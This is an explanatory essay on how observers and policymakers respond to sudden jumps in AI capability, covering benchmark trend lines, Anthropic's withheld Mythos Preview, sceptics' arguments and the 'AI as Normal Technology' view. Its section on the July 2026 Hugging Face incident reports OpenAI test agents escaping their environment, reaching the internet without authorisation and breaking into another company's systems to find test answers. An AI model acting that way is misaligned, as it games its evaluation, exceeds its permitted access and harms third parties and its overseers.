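# How observers and policymakers should respond to sudden jumps in AI capability

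## What a sudden jump in AI capability is, and why it calls for a response

A capability jump is a gain in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that is larger, or comes earlier, than the recent trend led people to expect. Because the definition depends partly on expectations, AI can improve a great deal without a jump if people saw the improvement coming. Jumps draw attention outside the field because security practices, laws and investment plans rest on guesses about what AI can do, and a jump can make those guesses wrong within weeks.

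Two events in 2026 brought the subject to politicians' attention. In April the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, but withheld it from the public because of its skill at finding flaws in software. In July a competitor, OpenAI, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that carries out a long task step by step using tools such as a web browser.) Whether either event was a jump depends on the earlier trend, which people have to work out from test scores.

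### How researchers draw the trend

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, such as a few hundred programming problems, on which every model gets a score. Once the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark hardly shows further gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) observes that most benchmarks reach that point within years or even months.

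Their remedy is a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks so that all models fit on one trend line. The statistics resemble those behind school examinations. Each model gets an ability θ, and each question gets a difficulty b and a "discrimination" a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the version in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and about 73% when ability is one unit higher and a is 1. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers. Two models that never took the same test still end up on one scale, as long as other models link the tests.

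Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so at that rate it would have scored near 160. It scored 161.7, with a margin of error from about 159 to 165. That is six or seven weeks ahead of the trend, a difference well within that margin. The model set a record on the index, but its score does not indicate a jump in capability.

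### Four things that look alike

A single release can lie above an unchanged trend. If the next release falls back to the trend, forecasters have little to revise. Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places it about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw. That estimate has a wide margin of error, from 3 to 13 months, and people still dispute how much of a leap the model was overall.

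A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress. The best-documented one dates from 2024 and coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so even this break may cover a narrower range of abilities than it appears to.

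The break is also hard to date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out that September. It also cites a separate measure on which progress sped up in October.

If analysts disagree about the date two years later, nobody should expect to recognise a trend break on the day of a launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied Mythos Preview, reported that the company's own version of the index had bent upward. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the bend. Anthropic added that it did not know whether the faster pace would continue with later models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the same figures, raises the possibility that the boost was the start of a faster trend. Some evidence now supports that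 possibility. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. According to Globaia, METR also conceded that the public has to take much of this on trust.

Sometimes an apparent jump is the late discovery of an ability the model already had. Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, so they cannot list all its abilities. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1* uses lying to illustrate the limits of such testing. If a model lies in one test out of a hundred, the testers know that it can lie, but if it never lies, they learn little beyond how it behaved in those tests. Months after release, users may discover abilities the testers missed, which looks to the public like a sudden advance.

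Finally, a sudden spread in use can look like a jump in capability. Economists call the spread of a technology into products, habits, organisations and laws its diffusion, and it can surge for reasons that have little to do with what the technology can do. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days of its release, as CFG recall, but that number measures how many people tried a free product, not how much the underlying model had improved on its predecessor.

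Real cases combine these. After Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious software flaws on public record rose sharply. For 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI counted 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. A better model probably explains part of the rise. But earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the programme included up to $100 million in free usage, so part of the rise may reflect more people searching for them.

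Each kind of jump calls for a different response. After one unusually strong release, defenders may have to patch their software this month, but ten-year forecasts can stay as they are. After a trend break, any plan with a date in it needs to be reviewed. If the ability was there all along, the fault lies in the testing. A surge in use can strain schools and employers even in a year when the most capable models barely improve.

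### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, after a 24-hour internal safety review, the first the company had held before using a model internally. On April 7, Anthropic announced the model and said it would not release it to the public. In the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in an operating system known for tight security.

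Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic provided $100 million in usage credits and donated another $4 million to open-source security groups. It wrote in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, had not required it to hold the model back, so the decision was a judgement call.

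The purpose was to gain what policy writers call adaptation time, the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when people can build defences. Anthropic expected this period to be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, it predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By then its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking and repairing them had become the slow part of the work. The company admitted about 150 more organisations. The same post describes the model as continuing a long-term trend, which seems slightly at odds with the "striking leap" of April, though both can be true of different measures. A week after that post, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to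 the public*.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company did not know which model the system used. It found no sign of tampering with the models and data it hosts for the public. It fixed the security flaws, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement.

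Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the intruder was a group of its own models. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced, in an environment without direct internet access. The models found a way out and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". It tightened its internal controls, even though this would slow its research, and restricted access to an unreleased research model that it later identified as mainly responsible.

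OpenAI published a fuller, less flattering account on August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, one of its teams had noticed an agent accessing the internet without authorisation. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that it estimated would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had switched it on for these tests. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for its latest models meant for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings, also on August 26, so the public did not have to rely on OpenAI alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, pointed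 to matters that the company had still not disclosed.

The general index shows no sign that this was a capability jump. GPT-5.6 Sol, the one publicly released model that OpenAI named, scores 161.1 in Epoch AI's published table, slightly below the 162.5 of Anthropic's Fable 5 from the month before. The research model that did most of the damage has no public score. The day after the disclosure, Epoch AI's Alexander Barry wrote that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led the organisation to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. So although the incident changed far more minds than the scores had, it is best understood as evidence of a capability that specialists had roughly measured and nearly everyone else had overlooked.

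### Who has to respond

Developers decide first, since they choose whether to release, withhold or pause. Everyone else decides with less information.

Researchers decide what to measure and whether to believe an announced gain. They can also drop their own projects for more urgent ones. Journalists decide whose account to print and how far to trust a company that describes the dangers of its own product, which can be hard to judge. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure much as the company had presented it, while the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the company's communication "top notch propaganda", according to a Wall Street Journal column that Mint republished. Investors decide where to put their money and on what terms. Some also have a public audience. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley, for example, responded to OpenAI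 by demanding a criminal investigation and real liability.

Legislators can create duties that bind every company. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the US House of Representatives from both parties introduced a bill that would require AI makers to build in a "kill switch" for the government to use. Bills take time, but regulators can act at once if an existing law gives them the power. On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used its export authority to bar foreign nationals from using that model and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The stated concern was a possible way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic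 considered a narrow problem. The department lifted the order on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. DW reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Five positions and four questions

Five positions are common among people who have thought about how to respond. Some dismiss most announced jumps as hype that serves the companies announcing them. Others accept that the gains are real but expect them to change society slowly, because new technology takes years or decades to spread. A third group wants to move faster, to collect the benefits and stay ahead of rivals. A fourth, which grew with the September 2026 calls for a slower pace, wants binding rules or slower development before the next jump. A fifth would build up information, expertise and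 legal powers now, before anyone knows which will be needed, and decide later what to do.

These camps disagree mainly about four questions of fact and judgement, though people often attribute the split to temperament, with optimists on one side and worriers on the other.

People disagree about whether a given jump in AI capability is real, as they did over Mythos Preview and the mathematical results of autumn 2026. Those who conclude that it isn't have little reason to consider a response, while the rest still have to judge how quickly its effects will arrive. A model that finds software flaws can affect a bank within days, but one that drafts legal documents will take longer because courts and insurers have to accept it and people have to change their habits. People also weigh the risks of regulating too early and too late very differently. Hasty rules may block useful work and prove hard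 to repeal, while late rules may follow damage that nobody can undo.

It remains unclear whether AI companies will continue to show restraint while competing with one another. Anthropic held a model back while predicting that others would match it within a year, and OpenAI delayed its largest training run without any promise that its rivals would do the same. According to Mint, Elon Musk, who runs a competing AI company, has argued that rivals have a reason to keep one another honest. That July, David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, drew a different lesson from the rivalry, arguing that America will win as long as it does not burden itself with unnecessary rules.

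## The case that announced jumps are mostly hype

News of a capability jump usually comes from a company that sells the capability. Sceptics start from this conflict of interest. They distrust the company's warnings as much as its boasts, because saying that a model is too dangerous to release also implies that it is very capable.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, uses the term "doom trolling" for AI companies' alarming warnings about their own technology. His *Dear AI Companies* asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Ordinary companies don't talk like that, so Newport looks for what AI companies gain by it. In a June 2026 New York Times op-ed, quoted at length in West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the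 Nobel* (2026), he suggests that alarm makes the technology look powerful before a share sale and attracts engineers who already share the fear. It may also lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often so that they burden newcomers most. David Sacks has made the same accusation.

Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, applied this argument to the September calls for a slower pace. Asianet Newsable reported that he called them self-serving, because "competition is coming up fast", and described talk of dangerous AI as useful "hype & puffery" before a share sale. The sums involved justify some suspicion. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion when it went public that November, the largest initial share sale in history according to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*.

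Timnit Gebru thinks the alarm also hides how badly the products work. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, she argued that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she discusses the environmental damage from data centres, which she considers largely unnecessary. On this view, debating extinction leaves parliaments less time to address harms people can already see.

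That last claim is partly testable. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published experiments in which more than 10,000 people read different headlines about AI. Those who read about existential risk worried more about catastrophe, but they didn't worry less about bias or misinformation. The argument may still hold for parliaments, because legislators' time is more limited than readers' capacity for concern.

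### Doubting the machine and doubting the motive

Opponents tend to treat these critics as a bloc, but they disagree on much. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom journalists often group with them, reject the label of sceptic. Gebru doubts both the capability and the motive, while Burry mostly doubts the price. He has written that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, "are not AI and won't be AGI" (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Valuation At $965B Could Swallow Domino's, Clorox*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that matches people at most tasks. Yet he also told a reader, "I have never said that LLMs would stop improving" (Asianet Newsable, *Michael Burry Says Anthropic's IPO Filing Changes Nothing*).

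In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has criticised LLMs for years, largely accepts that AI insiders who warn of extinction are sincere. He relies partly on Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years. Marcus replies that technical skill doesn't make someone an expert on how wars or societies work. He also thinks a decade of such talk has mainly made the companies richer, because each new alarm brings in more venture capital.

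Newport's view of the companies' motives has shifted the same way. In June he posed a dilemma: either the companies believe their warnings and ought to stop at once, or they don't and are frightening millions of people for money. By September, conversations with people connected to the companies had convinced him that belief drives much of their irresponsible behaviour, as he wrote in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He remains certain that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can build a superintelligence. His dilemma was always a moral argument, and if the first half of it is true, the companies are behaving terribly and the danger is real.

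*Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, a Wall Street Journal column from September that the Hindustan Times republished, disputes the urgency but has little quarrel with the AI companies. The columnist calls Anthropic and OpenAI "incomparable U.S. assets" and argues that they already hold back dangerous models for fear of lawsuits. OpenAI's Astra model drew one user a schematic of a jet engine but didn't build the engine, and the columnist thinks AI still lacks the practical knowledge that people gain by doing things. People are also restrained by shame and disgust, and the columnist expects agents to spread slowly until someone finds out whether AI can be given an equivalent to keep it from bad acts that programmers can't specify in advance.

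Gebru and the columnist therefore disagree about whether existing law restrains the companies. The Hugging Face break-in supports Gebru, or at least counts against the column. Fear of lawsuits over a product gives a company a reason not to release it, but the models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

### GPT-2 and other early alarms

The usual example of an alarm that came to little is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, so it first released only a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). It then released larger versions in stages, under a plan described in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out in November. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence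 of misuse so far".

OpenAI and its partners had studied GPT-2's potential for misuse fairly thoroughly. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

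The caution itself probably did little to prevent the harm. The half-size version had been public since August and was nearly as convincing, and other groups had released larger models by November. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the work was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, though it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare.

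Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time and now at Anthropic, later concluded that well-founded forecasts of AI harm eventually come true, but that forecasters are poor at judging when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). That seems a fair reading of GPT-2. OpenAI had warned that misuse would become more likely as such models grew more reliable, and fraudsters now use language models other than GPT-2.

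Cybersecurity has followed a similar course. In 2024, researchers found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known software flaws they gave it, while GPT-3.5 could exploit almost none. Newport cites this result in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* to argue that Mythos Preview's skill was nothing new. But the result was also a warning, which looked premature until OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later.

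Other predictions have failed so far. Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that most forecasts by people who work in AI have been wrong. A likely example is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still train radiologists ten years later. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Hinton recently called Hubinger's estimate of extinction "not unreasonable". His error about radiologists is a reason to trust his timing less, but it does little to settle what will happen in the next decade.

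### Why an interested party can still be right

A company's motive to exaggerate makes its announcement of a jump weaker evidence, but the announcement may still be true. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has made a real jump. The company would announce a real jump 90% of the time, and would present a routine improvement as a jump 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the announcement raises the probability of a real jump from 30% to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%.

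Those numbers are invented. But if the company would announce a jump whether or not it was real, the person's estimate should stay at 30%. The company's motive is a reason to ignore the press release, but sceptics sometimes go further and treat it as evidence against the claim. Outside evidence changes the estimate far more. If an independent test would pass 95% of real jumps and 5% of false ones, a pass raises the same person's estimate from 39% to about 92%.

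The clearest case so far came on November 20, 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had a strong interest in the claim, and he acknowledged that the timing invited a cynical reading, which he rejected. But the proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reported that two independent groups declared "full confidence" in it the next day.

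Anthropic chose what to publish, but the complaint about hand-picked demonstrations doesn't weaken the proof, which holds whatever else Claude failed at in the same weeks. Selection matters much more when a company wants people to believe that a model usually succeeds, or that it will do as well on other tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

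Few claims come with a proof that a computer can check, so it helps to ask what the warning cost the company. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay critical of the Mythos coverage, quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin on Anthropic's revenue, which had climbed from a rate of $9 billion a year to $30 billion in three months. A company growing that fast gives up substantial revenue when it keeps its best model off the market. A sceptic might answer that limiting access increases demand, and that large customers got the model anyway. The theory that companies raise alarm to promote a share sale fits OpenAI less well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out going public in 2026 and gave safety as the reason, though the company may have had other reasons to wait.

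If the fear is a sales pitch, people should express it more strongly in public than in private. Coxon reported the opposite, saying that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press but express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, which Hubinger supports, but internal messages could confirm or refute it, and courts can sometimes obtain those.

### The sceptics' own forecasts

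Sceptics have also made predictions, and those about the pace of progress have held up poorly. In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 the following March. Marcus has defended the essay as an argument about reliability and reasoning. That fairly describes much of the text, but the title was a broader claim.

GPT-5's release in August 2025 set off another round of doubt about AI progress. Many users found the model disappointing, and Newport asked in the New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Models kept improving, and within nine months GPT-5.5 Pro had set a record on Epoch AI's index, in line with the existing trend.

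Many plateau forecasts rely on the S-curve, the observation that research fields advance quickly and then run into diminishing returns. From the New World's *AI 2027* cites antibiotics, railways and computer processors as examples. AI progress will presumably flatten too, but forecasters can't use the analogy to predict when, because the steep part of the curve looks much the same whether the flattening is one year away or twenty.

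Marcus made a narrower forecast in 2025, after researchers at Apple found that reasoning models could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, only when it had few disks. He concluded that anyone who saw LLMs as a direct route to a transformative AGI was "kidding themselves". In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he supports this with a robotics experiment from Tufts University. A hybrid of a neural network and a conventional planning program completed 95% of trials on a three-block version of the puzzle, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. On an unfamiliar four-block version, the hybrid completed 78% of trials and the neural models completed none.

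This forecast is still unresolved. The Riemann proof is evidence against any general claim that LLMs cannot handle long chains of reasoning, although Marcus could fairly reply that Lean is the kind of rule-based software he wants neural networks to work with. Independent experts underestimated AI here too. Some forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain unproven until 2035, and a month before the proof, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050.

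Some sceptics have also been as credulous as the journalists they criticise. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* describes how accounts with large followings spread a graduate student's supposed refutation of the Riemann proof. She kept promoting it after Lean's maintainers had confirmed the proof. Newport made a smaller mistake about Mythos Preview by counting one outside test as two, as a reader pointed out.

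### What follows for researchers, investors and governments

Newport advises anyone who follows AI news to disregard almost everything the companies claim until outsiders have verified it. For researchers, this means checking announced gains before changing their plans. Marcus also wants funding for approaches other than ever larger LLMs. The linguist Emily Bender wants journalists to treat a wider range of people as experts.

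Burry asks investors to set capability aside. "The tech is improving and that has nothing to do with any short thesis", he told the reader who had raised the failed plateau forecasts. He worries about debt and about commitments that far exceed income, which could make shares look too expensive even to an investor who believes in every announced jump. IBTimes UK's *Michael Burry Won't Touch Anthropic's $1.4 Trillion IPO* reported that Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion, much of it after 2030, and had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

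Governments get conflicting advice. The Hindustan Times column calls it an illusion that any specific and urgent measure would reduce the long-term risk, while Gebru wants courts to apply existing law. Newport and Marcus, who both doubt that superintelligence is near, want governments to do more. Newport compares OpenAI's hacking tests to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one avoids crashing for long enough, and now favours intervention. Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic*, complained that "we were played", but still took the demonstration as proof that regulation and technical defences need work.

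If the sceptics are wrong about a particular jump, the harm from believing them depends on how long verification takes. Verifying the Riemann proof took a day. Most outsiders could not test Mythos Preview while Anthropic withheld it, and Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year, so a bank that waited for independent confirmation might have lost much of the time it had to prepare. If the alarm had been false, a bank that acted on it would have spent some weeks patching software that probably needed patching anyway. False alarms are riskier for governments. *GPT2 five years on* reproduces a passage in which Clark warns that states rarely give back the powers they acquire. A law passed in response to a false alarm could therefore remain in force long after people had forgotten the model.

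## The case that jumps are real but change society slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to keep growing more capable indefinitely. They think each gain will take decades to change the economy, whereas most people who share their expectation foresee upheaval. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in "AI as Normal Technology", a long essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

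The word "normal" has confused many readers. As the two use it, it also covers electricity and the internet. They later wrote in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology, that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. They included "normal" because they were arguing against people who treat AI as something like a new species that may escape human control.

### From invention to adaptation

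A new capability changes society in four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it. Next, people learn to use the products and change their habits. Finally, organisations, laws and customs adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of them.

Product development is slow wherever mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through similar practice and correction, but that took more than two decades because developers could expand each round of driving only as far as was safe. Tests can also mislead. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in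 hospitals. One of its signals was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

A new product can reach millions of people very quickly, but they still have to work out what it is good for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor model the last stage on electrification. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to hire and train differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. No manual described these arrangements, so each industry had to find them by experiment.

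This limits how soon a capability jump can change society. If inventing a capability takes two years and the later stages take twenty, a laboratory that works twice as fast brings the effects forward by one year.

AI may not need decades, because most offices already have the computers people use it on, whereas electrification required new wiring and new buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant availability has probably sped up diffusion slightly, but they think it mostly makes diffusion feel faster. People who came to the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper. Now anyone who hears about a new use of AI has to decide at once whether to try it.

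In late 2026, some observers still saw little sign of a rush to adopt AI. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference of historians that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* noted that AI could solve famous mathematical problems, while its columnist's bank still lacked a chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer.

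### Why no threshold brings sudden effects

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in May 2025 in their newsletter (then called AI Snake Oil), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a company building AGI would not be the decisive moment many people expect. They contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it changed world politics at once. AGI would be much harder to recognise. OpenAI had just released o3, a reasoning model that could search the web and use other tools, and some prominent commentators were calling it a kind of AGI while others saw a marginal improvement.

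People care about AGI's effects but have to define it by the system's properties. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Reaching that point would matter enormously, but it depends on what people allow as well as what the system can do. However able an AI is, it can't replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on patients. Exam scores are easier to obtain but much less informative. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests legal knowledge far more than the skills of practising law.

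Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to the system, from power, which people give the system by letting it act in the world. They think people can keep very capable AI under control by limiting that power. They also think businesses will usually want to do this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this part of the argument. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor summed up their thesis as the claim that AI's benefits and risks arise during deployment, not development. But OpenAI's agents did their damage during development. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI gave the agents too much power, but that would mean a leading company failed to take the precautions that its own interests were supposed to encourage.

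### What one release can tell a forecaster

Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after the disappointment over GPT-5. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote it, found this strange because they had never predicted that capabilities would stall. A weak release therefore didn't support their view, and they added that a breakthrough the next day wouldn't undermine it. They suggested that if a single product update can change someone's view of where AI is heading, that person had little evidence to begin with.

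This is sensible advice for anyone forecasting social change, but it also means that most of the news people follow can't count against the thesis. Fast adoption in high-stakes work would count against it, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the adoption rate a key metric to track. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might count against it too. In 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. In August 2026 they still argued, based on two case studies, that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. The Mint columnist wrote three months later that AI companies were using self-improvement techniques on unreleased models. Both claims may be right, since a company can automate much of its research work before it can automate the choice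 of what to investigate.

The original essay contains two predictions about capability itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They concede that the predictions need careful wording. They give little weight to persuasion experiments in which people donate a small bonus to charity, since people often do that anyway. The persuasion prediction matters more to their argument, because an AI that could talk its supervisors into anything would be much harder to control.

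### A policy for two possible futures

Governments have to act before anyone knows whether this view is right, and a policy that protects against one future can make another worse. If AI may become an uncontrollable superintelligence, it makes sense to confine it to a few closely watched companies. But if AI is a normal technology, the main danger comes from people who use it for their own ends. Confining it would then concentrate power and leave many applications dependent on the same model and its flaws.

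Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that probability estimates can settle the choice. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from the record of earlier crashes, but AI catastrophes have no such record, and experts' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore look for measures that would help, or at least do no harm, in either future.

Governments can reduce uncertainty by paying for better research and requiring companies to report failures. Researchers know little about how criminals and other attackers use AI, partly because the public databases of incidents rely on news reports.

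Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence against catastrophic risk is resilience, the ability of institutions and infrastructure to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They would protect the free press and whistleblowers, bring more technical experts into government, and help defenders adopt AI. They think these steps are worthwhile whatever AI becomes. They also favour competition among developers and the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, but they recommend caution because both could make a superintelligence harder to control.

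They also want governments to help AI spread, since a country can invent something and still fail to benefit from it. For example, a US law passed in 2000 helped online commerce grow by giving electronic signatures legal force. But officials can also move too fast, as when New York City released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose most attempts to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They call an intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who wouldn't be directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal government process. The more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger its justification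 must be. By that standard, the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 in June was fairly extraordinary. It responded to a possible weakness in the safeguards, it burdened Anthropic and its customers, and the executive branch acted alone.

The essay's main cautionary example is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the foundation of online banking. Controls on nuclear weapons have been more enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they have come at enormous cost. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect rivals to match the leading models within months. They accept that a delay of a few months can help if defenders use it to prepare.

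### Whether electricity is the right comparison

Forecasters often predict a new case from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same reference class as electricity, computers and the internet. They acknowledge that they are assuming this in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an online response, rejects the comparison but partly accepts the policy. It argues that because AI is strange, defenders should not be slowed down while adversaries improve their attacks. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) thinks the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can eventually do everything people do, and do it better. If it can, theahura argues, no jobs will be left for people. Theahura proposes paying enough people to record themselves doing a job, then training the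 next model on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people will move to tasks AI hasn't yet automated, as they did when machines took over manual work. This doesn't rebut theahura's claim that no such tasks will remain. Their point about permission is stronger, because it applies however capable the AI becomes. Even a perfect AI medical researcher would have to wait for patients to complete a trial. So theahura could be right about where the economy ends up but wrong to expect it so soon.

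### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

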